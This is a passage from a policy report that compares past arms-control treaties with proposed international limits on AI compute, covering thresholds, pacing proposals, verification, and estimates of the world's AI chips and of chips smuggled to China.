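Capital ships were the largest warships, mainly battleships. The limits set a 5:5:3 ratio among the three leading navies. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan accepted the lowest figure partly because the deal also required the United States to reduce its fleet, which made that fleet less of a threat in the Pacific.

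The treaty named the 70 capital ships that the five powers could keep. The three largest navies had to disable most of the others within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen. With a few exceptions, no power could start a new capital ship for ten years. After that, a power could replace a ship only when it reached twenty years of age, and only within the ceiling.

No inspectors checked any of this. The powers had to tell each other when they began and finished building a replacement ship and give its main dimensions, and otherwise they relied on their own intelligence gathering. Vaynman and Volpe explain that this was acceptable because a battleship's heavy guns and armor made it easy to recognize, even in a shipyard.

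The Washington treaty halted the race in battleships, and in 1930 the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London, extended the building holiday through 1936. But the Washington treaty limited only the size of smaller warships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and not their number. Navies responded by building cruisers up to those limits, so the London treaty added ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Some Japanese cruisers exceeded 10,000 tons, but foreign observers could not easily measure the excess from a distance. At the end of 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

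The shift to cruisers is the clearest warning that companies could respond to a compute limit by building whatever it leaves out. If a treaty limited only large clusters, companies could build more clusters just below the limit. If it limited 8-bit operations, they could invest in faster memory. The replacement rule might transfer better to compute. A treaty could let companies install new chips only if they retired the same amount of capacity, measured in H100-equivalents.

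In other ways a battleship was far easier to limit. A treaty can list seventy ships but not 20 million chips. A ship took years to build in a known yard and served for twenty, so a ten-year pause in building left most of the existing fleets in service. AI hardware lasts only several years, so a ten-year ban on new chips would leave its owners with very little. Navies could also convert merchant ships by adding guns, so the treaty banned peacetime preparations for this, except strengthening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. A merchant ship with a few guns was still a poor warship, whereas a chip moved from inference to training loses no performance.

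### The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993)

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons completely but leaves the chemical industry free to grow. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose, such as making medicines or plastics, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The same chemical can therefore be legal in one factory and illegal in another.

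The convention divides the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules. The first contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and each country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The second covers chemicals that can be made into weapons but that industry also uses in modest amounts. The third covers dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors may also visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals, because they might be able to produce more dangerous ones.

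Companies report their production through their governments, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit a selection of the plants. The inspectors compare the equipment and records with what was declared and look for signs of banned chemicals. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. For example, an inspection of an ordinary organic chemicals plant may last no more than 24 hours.

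By July 2023, the countries that had declared chemical weapons stockpiles had destroyed them all. But declarations were not always complete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the weapons it had declared, yet investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Lamberth and Scharre count the convention among the most effective arms agreements, despite violators like Syria.

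Thousands of commercial plants fall under the convention, and companies have accepted routine visits without closing down or losing all their secrets. This is strong evidence that arms control can deal with private industry. Inspectors could in principle visit data centers in a similar way.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what companies do with their plants but not how many they build, so it offers little evidence about whether a capacity limit could hold. Armed forces had also largely lost interest in chemical weapons, while they are eager to use AI. Banned chemicals can leave residues in pipes and soil for inspectors to test. When an AI training run ends, however, the chips can start another job at once, and the main evidence is in digital records that the operator controls.

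### The Iran nuclear deal (2015)

Iran's nuclear deal comes closest to a capacity limit, because it covered machines, the material they produced and the workshops that could build more of them. Iran agreed to it in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It was meant to keep Iran from quickly producing the uranium for a bomb.

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the type that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges enrich it by spinning uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Power reactors typically need uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons need about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so nobody can tell a civilian program from a military one by looking at the machines.

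The deal's technical terms are in *Annex I*, which set the following limits:

| Item | Limit or measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Places where Iran could enrich uranium | Natanz only | 15 years |
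| Key centrifuge parts | Continuous monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring of all supplies | 25 years |

Under the nuclear deal, Iran put about 11,000 of the more than 16,000 centrifuges at Natanz into storage, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Its uranium stock fell from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

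#### Breakout time

Cold War negotiators used the word "breakout" for a sudden build-up beyond a treaty's limits. In the Iran talks, breakout time came to mean the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer. The Obama administration put Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months, and negotiators designed the limits to extend it to at least a year. The basic relationship is simple:

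breakout time ≈ enrichment work still to do ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each one does per year)

Iran was limited to 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s, which did less work than its newer models, which were three to five times as powerful. The limits on the uranium stock and its enrichment level kept the remaining work large, because much of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is already done by the time it reaches 3.67%. Negotiators could trade one limit against another as long as Iran would still need more than a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

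A limit on compute could use a similar formula that divides the FLOP still to perform by the number of chips times their speed. The previous section's figure of 8,000 H100s for a one-year breakout time came from this calculation.

#### How inspectors checked

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, could visit the Natanz plant every day. The deal let it use electronic seals and instruments that measured the enrichment level continuously. Surplus centrifuges stayed in a monitored hall, and Iran could take one out only to replace a machine that the IAEA had confirmed was broken.

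The deal also covered manufacturing. The IAEA concentrated on two hard-to-make parts: rotor tubes, which spin inside the centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of tube. Iran had to declare every tube and bellows, and the IAEA could number and count them. Iran also had to declare the machines that made these parts and let them be monitored continuously. It could build new IR-1s only if its reserve fell to 500 or below, and then only fast enough to replace breakages. Without such rules, Iran might have kept exactly 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz while it built thousands more for a secret plant.

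Monitoring of centrifuge parts such as rotor tubes was to last twice as long as the limit on the number of centrifuges. For compute, the equivalents of rotor tubes could be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

If the IAEA suspected secret work at an undeclared site, it could ask for access. Iran and the IAEA then had 14 days to agree on a solution, a commission of the deal's parties had 7 more to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had 3 to comply. This 24-day maximum was acceptable for uranium, which leaves traces that are hard to remove. A cluster of a million H100s could complete eight 10²⁶ FLOP training runs in that time.

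#### What happened

In the nuclear deal's first years, the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had not found a major violation. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% limit and close to weapons grade.

Monitoring also declined. Iran ended much of the additional access in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed all the surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it.

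The loss is permanent because inspectors keep a running total, starting with a full inventory, then adding each new part and subtracting each broken one. If they miss a year of production, they can't know how many parts Iran made that year, and every later total carries the same uncertainty. They can still count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they can't establish that there are no others.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors had visited, but some centrifuges probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. PBS News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* that by February 2026 the IAEA could not give the size, composition or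 location of Iran's enriched uranium stock.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, just before the bombing began, and as of November 2026 had never let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot continue while it faces military threats, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

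The deal therefore showed that inspectors can verify a limit on industrial capacity in detail while the parties support it. The deal failed because governments withdrew their support. The technical methods had worked, but inspectors could not keep using them without access.

A similar break in reporting would do damage faster with compute. Suppose a treaty created a registry of each AI chip's owner and location from manufacture to disposal, and a country stopped reporting to it. If that country's stock doubled every nine months, half of its capacity would be missing from the registry after nine months. Inspectors would have two advantages they lacked in Iran. Iran made its own centrifuges, while most AI chips cross borders and leave sales records abroad, so inspectors could reconstruct part of the missing record. Missing chips would also matter less over the years as they wore out and newer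 ones outperformed them. Neither advantage would help much with a country that made its own chips and kept making them.

#### Where the comparison fails

The Iran nuclear deal limited a few thousand centrifuges at a small number of sites, and these contributed little to Iran's economy. The Colossus 2 data center alone has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s, and hundreds of thousands of businesses depend on the industry that built it. The other parties to the Iran deal accepted no limits on their own enrichment, whereas a worldwide compute agreement would have to restrict the countries that wrote it.

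Nuclear inspectors could also measure the line between permitted and prohibited work. Klyman and Piliero argue that civilian and military nuclear programs are easy to separate because power stations never need bomb-grade material. Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology as hard to distinguish because the same plant can make fuel for either. Both are right. The machines look alike, but an instrument can show whether the uranium is enriched to 3.67% or 90%. For AI, the closest equivalent to enrichment level is the number of operations that went into a model, which no instrument can measure from the finished model.

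The limit on stocks is the hardest part of the deal to apply to AI. Inspectors could weigh Iran's surplus uranium and confirm that it had left the country. The equivalent for AI is a partly trained model, for which much of the computation is already done. If a developer has saved a model after 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, it needs only another 10²⁵ to reach 10²⁶. On 100,000 H100s, that takes about three days, compared with 29 for the full run. The developer can copy the saved model in minutes and store the copy on a few drives small enough to fit in a desk drawer.

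## What exactly could a limit apply to?

The Iran deal limited centrifuges, uranium and workshops together, because Iran could have got around a limit on any one of them. Negotiators on compute would also have to decide what to limit. They could limit the computation that goes into one model, the size of a cluster, the total capacity an owner holds, the output of chip factories or the yearly growth in capacity. They could also set no limits and only require owners to declare what they have.

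| Object of the limit | What it restrains | What it leaves free | Effect when industry expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per training run | The largest new models | Number of chips, number of runs, inference | Ceiling stays the same, but more sites could break it, and faster |
| Cluster size | Speed of a single run | Number of clusters | Companies build more clusters just below the limit |
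| Total capacity held | All AI work, harmless or not | How owners divide chips among jobs | Limit binds, and costs more as demand grows |
| Chip production | Growth of world supply | Existing chips and their use | Supply still grows, but more slowly |
| Rate of growth | Pace of expansion | Existing chips, and some new ones | Permitted total rises every year |
| Declaration only | Secrecy | Everything else | Register has to grow with the industry |

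A limit on computation per training run targets new models, so companies can still serve customers with as many chips as they like. But to enforce it, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing, whereas a limit on total capacity only requires them to find and count the chips. The United States once planned to cap capacity country by country in its export rules.

Cluster limits, which restrict how many chips can exchange data at high speed, have become less promising. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) says that data centers could impose them fairly quickly by using slower cables. However, it cites work in which Google DeepMind trained models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups of chips and got comparable results. The paper concludes that cluster limits make sense only alongside limits on total computation.

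#### Production, growth and declarations

Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose production quotas, modeled partly on the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances. Governments would license chipmakers and adjust the quotas as risks and demand changed.

If governments froze chip output at today's rate, the world's stock of chips would still grow. If sales have doubled every nine months for some time, a year's production at today's rate equals about 92% of all the compute ever sold, so the stock would nearly double in the first year. If chips last five years, it would level off at about 4.6 times its present size. To hold the stock at today's level in the long run, governments would have to cut output to about a fifth of the current rate, just enough to replace chips that wear out.

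A limit on the rate of growth would be easier to agree on, because nobody would have to switch off chips they have paid for. But at 25% a year, permitted capacity would triple in five years. The rule would also preserve the lead of whoever started with the most chips, so countries that were behind would have little reason to accept it.

Declarations are the least burdensome option. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a global registry in which chipmakers would report how many chips they make, what those chips can do and who buys them. The registry wouldn't stop any sale, but governments could use it to spot suspicious orders, and they would need something like it to enforce any of the other limits.

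### The Scher draft

A full draft treaty shows how several of these limits could fit together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress toward AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such systems as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either could veto its decisions. The draft sorts training runs by size:

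| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

A developer in the middle band would first submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could ask for saved copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model's abilities worried them. The coalition could make exceptions to the ban for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

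Further training has a separate limit because 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already existed by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them openly, so governments could not recall them, but they could still try to prevent large modifications.

Training rules alone would be easy to evade on hidden hardware, so the draft also covers chips. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, register it and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals could afford. The same rule would apply to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, including some that a limit on operations per second would not cover. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely.

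Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap yearly production, allowing for replacement and "modest expansion". If inspectors could not determine what a site's chips were doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

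The figure of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit operations at half the chips' peak rate:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

An unregistered cluster could reach the monitored band in about a week but would need a hundred times as long, or two years, to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Declared sites have no such margin. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, and Colossus 2 could do it in less than forty minutes. The draft leaves this capacity in place and relies on inspectors to watch it continuously. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the breakout time is too short. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories. They decided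 against dismantling them because it would give up the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that monitoring would work.

They also concede that the treaty would mean forgoing useful new abilities, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, so they suggest that governments begin with transparency measures and build up to the full treaty.

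### Rival thresholds

Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify numbers: those by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and co-authors, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). Laws already in force in the European Union and California also use compute thresholds.

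| Proposal or law | Ban above | Duties, license or monitoring above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, license above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, license above 10¹⁸ |
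| EU AI Act | No ban | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California's SB 53 | No ban | 10²⁶ FLOP | None |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a ban at 10²⁷ would have permitted it and stopped only larger successors. A ban at 10²⁴ would rule out any new model trained with even a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model takes, and they consider it far worse to set the threshold too high than too low.

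The limits on processing speed make the higher bans stricter than they look. At the H100's 16-bit peak rate, Miotti's limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is about 10,000 chips, and Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ is about 100,000. At 40% of peak, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take more than nine months under Aguirre's limit and nearly eight years under Miotti's, so in practice Miotti's speed limit would make such a run impractical well before it reached the ban's threshold. If applied to single data centers, either limit would also require drastic changes at existing sites. Colossus 2, for example, has about eleven times the capacity Aguirre would allow.

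The EU and California thresholds impose duties on developers rather than banning training. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's law requires developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the largest of these developers must also publish a safety plan. A company that accepts these duties may train a model of any size. Setting a threshold for duties too low creates extra paperwork, whereas a ban at the same level would end the project. This is one reason legislators have agreed on thresholds for duties while the bans remain proposals.

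### Pacing proposals

In 2026, people at the AI companies began asking for something between duties and a ban. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on July 28 with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories worry that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, while competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask for tools to slow this down but do not specify what to limit or by how much, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

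Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. A further rule would block training or deployment when a model's abilities had outrun its safety measures.

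Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work may continue. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Parekh, Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

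A waiting period does not limit chips or computation. If the world's capacity doubles every nine months, it will grow by 16% to 26% during a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the next training run can use all of it. Staff can also continue their research with older models. The wait is most useful if new models would otherwise speed up research very quickly, because it guarantees some time for testing between generations, however many chips a company has.

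Enforcement would depend on the evaluators inside the companies. Safety research and capability research use the same models on the same chips, so somebody would have to judge the purpose of each project. An American law would also not bind Chinese competitors. According to Parekh, Amodei himself estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and several long waits a year could use up much of it.

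California legislators are considering a similar delay together with a limit on compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe a bill introduced in December 2026 that would restrict the share of its compute that a very large developer may devote to frontier research and development. The share would include experiments and AI agents as well as training runs, so the bill would cover a good deal that a FLOP threshold misses. It would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research and have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. (Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.)

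A percentage limit adjusts automatically as the industry grows, and no company has to give up chips, but a company that doubles its total compute would be allowed to double the compute it uses for research. Because operators can switch chips between inference and training within hours, regulators would have to monitor how each company uses its chips throughout the year.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

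Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed threshold permits better models every year. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *n* years the same amount of computation achieves what would have required *gⁿ* times as much at the start.

| Years since the threshold was fixed | At 1.5 times a year | At 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 27 |
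| 5 | 7.6 | 243 |

Scher and colleagues use the faster rate, which comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. After two years at that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as good as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. That is more compute than it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. After a little over six years, the same legal run would match GPT-6 Astra. At 1.5 times a year, matching GPT-6 Astra would take about seventeen years. How long a threshold stays useful therefore depends heavily on a rate that nobody can predict with confidence.

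Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and co-authors estimate that the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That is about two years of progress at the threefold rate. Regulators might have little warning of another such advance.

Heavier use of inference makes the threshold even less effective. Many models now answer hard questions better if they compute for longer before replying, and a limit on training does not count this computation. If longer inference improved a model as much as tripling its training compute, then together with two years of threefold annual progress, it would make a 10²⁴ FLOP model perform like one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The factor of three is only an illustration, but companies with more inference chips can do more of this computation.

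The Scher draft does not restrict most inference. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. Less than a year later, *Pacing the Frontier* reported that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating that research. If they are right, companies could obey every training limit and still make rapid progress by running existing models as researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would then have to control inference too, and that such controls would be more invasive.

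### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to lower the thresholds as methods improve. At the threefold rate, governments would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within about four years to keep the same level of ability off limits. The registration limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. By then the rules would cover many more universities and small companies, whose work is mostly harmless. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones at lower thresholds, though at greater expense. They expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first, because small sites are harder to find.

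Starting with a low threshold, as Scher and colleagues do, gives governments more time before they have to act, but it also immediately bans models that are probably safe.

Somebody also has to decide when to lower the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that meets regularly, and note that the European Commission can already update the EU threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. The panel could run a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less computation than before. Such tests are still imprecise, so the panel would need a large safety margin. At the threefold rate, a threshold that governments revise once a year is three times too loose by the end of the year.

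Faster revision has political drawbacks. Companies would plan billion-dollar projects without knowing whether the rules would still permit them at completion. Governments would also give officials the power to shut down an industry's main business. In the Scher draft, the head of the technical body can tighten a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. The United States or China could therefore block any lasting reduction in the threshold, perhaps when its own companies had the most to lose.

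The third remedy is to slow the research that makes thresholds obsolete. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The number of people to watch might be manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff.

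They call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", and the objections are serious. Since 1946, the United States has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but its courts have never settled whether this is constitutional when private citizens produce it. Useful and dangerous research also overlap, because a method that makes training cheaper helps a hospital as much as a frontier developer. A few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery without anyone noticing. And if AI systems take over much of the research, monitoring human researchers will reveal less about it.

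Research limits could be useful even if they worked imperfectly. If they slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the registration limit would take about seven years to fall from 16 H100s to one, instead of two and a half. Governments would have to weigh those extra years against restrictions on science that most of them have never imposed outside weapons research.

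## How can the world's AI chips be counted?

Enforcing a limit on chips requires an accurate count of them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks for inspectors: bringing newly made chips under monitoring, finding chips that already exist, and stopping owners from misusing monitored chips. The first two tasks serve completeness, which means that owners have declared every relevant chip. The third serves correctness, which means that owners use declared chips as they say they do.

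If every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Otherwise, they would have to keep searching as more chips went missing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could track new chips today, because so few companies make them, and could halt production as a last resort. They consider only technical feasibility, not whether companies or states would agree.

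Nobody has made a full inventory of existing chips, but researchers have estimated the total from company accounts. Their estimates show how much of an inventory could be completed before inspectors visit any sites.

### Estimating production

Epoch AI estimates how many of each chip model Nvidia and its competitor AMD have sold by dividing the companies' published revenue among the models and applying estimated prices. The mix of models matters a great deal, because the same revenue can mean fewer chips but more compute if more of the chips are newer, more expensive models. For example, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. At about $25,000 per chip, that sum would buy 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI instead assumes that half the chips were newer B200s, and estimates that there were about 80,000 chips with the computing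 power of 141,000 H100s.

According to Epoch AI, the lag between a chip's sale and its use arises partly because Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker. The estimates also leave out chip companies' unsold stock.

Estimates of chip sales can be checked against the supply of memory and packaging. In its *AI chip components documentation*, Epoch AI calculates how much of each component the estimated number of chips would have required, then compares the result with what suppliers could have made. It estimates supply from TSMC's wafer revenue, reports of packaging capacity and memory makers' disclosures. If the chips would have required more memory than the world produced, the sales estimate must be too high.

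Epoch AI found that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025. That left little for an unknown company to make comparable chips. Checking packaging and memory supply in this way is less useful for China's separate supply chain, which doesn't depend on TSMC. It also involves guesses about how many chips turn out faulty and how much memory each chip model contains.

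### Tracing chips to their owners

Nvidia regularly reports that large cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides this half among the companies using outside analysts' estimates. The research firm Omdia, for instance, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. Epoch AI then compares the results with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at its 2024 level in 2025, Meta would have been spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share from about 11% to 13%.

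Koopmanschap and Barten summarize the results for the end of 2025. They describe the units as chips, but Epoch AI's total is in H100-equivalents.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies Epoch AI could name | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese companies as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | |

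Ownership of AI chips is very concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An inventory could therefore cover most of the total by starting with these five American companies.

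But knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. The sites Epoch AI had identified held only about 15% of the total (3 million H100-equivalents). Epoch AI was looking for large sites and relied on public sources, so a government that could demand company records would do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the chips in the "other" group, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

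These figures are already out of date, because Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total will pass 50 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2026, and the 2025 ownership data will cover less than half of it.

Customs records are more up to date. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so trade data can show where the chips go next. Epoch AI's analysis of these records found that the United States received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026).

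### Estimating smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's.

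One line of evidence is public allegations that chips were diverted from legitimate trade or went missing. Epoch AI collected allegations from 2024 and 2025, which added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

The other line of evidence comes from dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each one handled, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000. The final estimate combines the two lines of evidence, with more weight on the diversion evidence.

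Both methods depend heavily on a few uncertain numbers:

- Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged diversions. One is Supermicro. The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.
- Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diversion comes to light, a figure based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range runs from 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. Before any other adjustment, 282,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 2.8 million at a 10% detection rate, but only about 350,000 at 80%.
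- For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, who each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The low ends multiply to fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends to 1.8 million.

Some cases also appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI notes that averaging the two estimates narrows the final interval, so the true uncertainty may be wider than that interval.

Other researchers have reached similar totals, but not independently. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* built on that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method of counting dealers. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public, and another large indictment could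 change the totals again.

Trade statistics are a more independent source. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the difference would pay for about 100,000 chips.

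Such gaps do not prove smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that trade records often disagree, partly because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. The paper still concludes, from high prices per server and private data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure includes cooling and other equipment, it equals around 750,000 chips at two kilowatts each.

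Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth only $13.4 million in total. Researchers can be fairly confident that smuggling is extensive, but they cannot say where most of the smuggled chips are.

### How much compute does China have?

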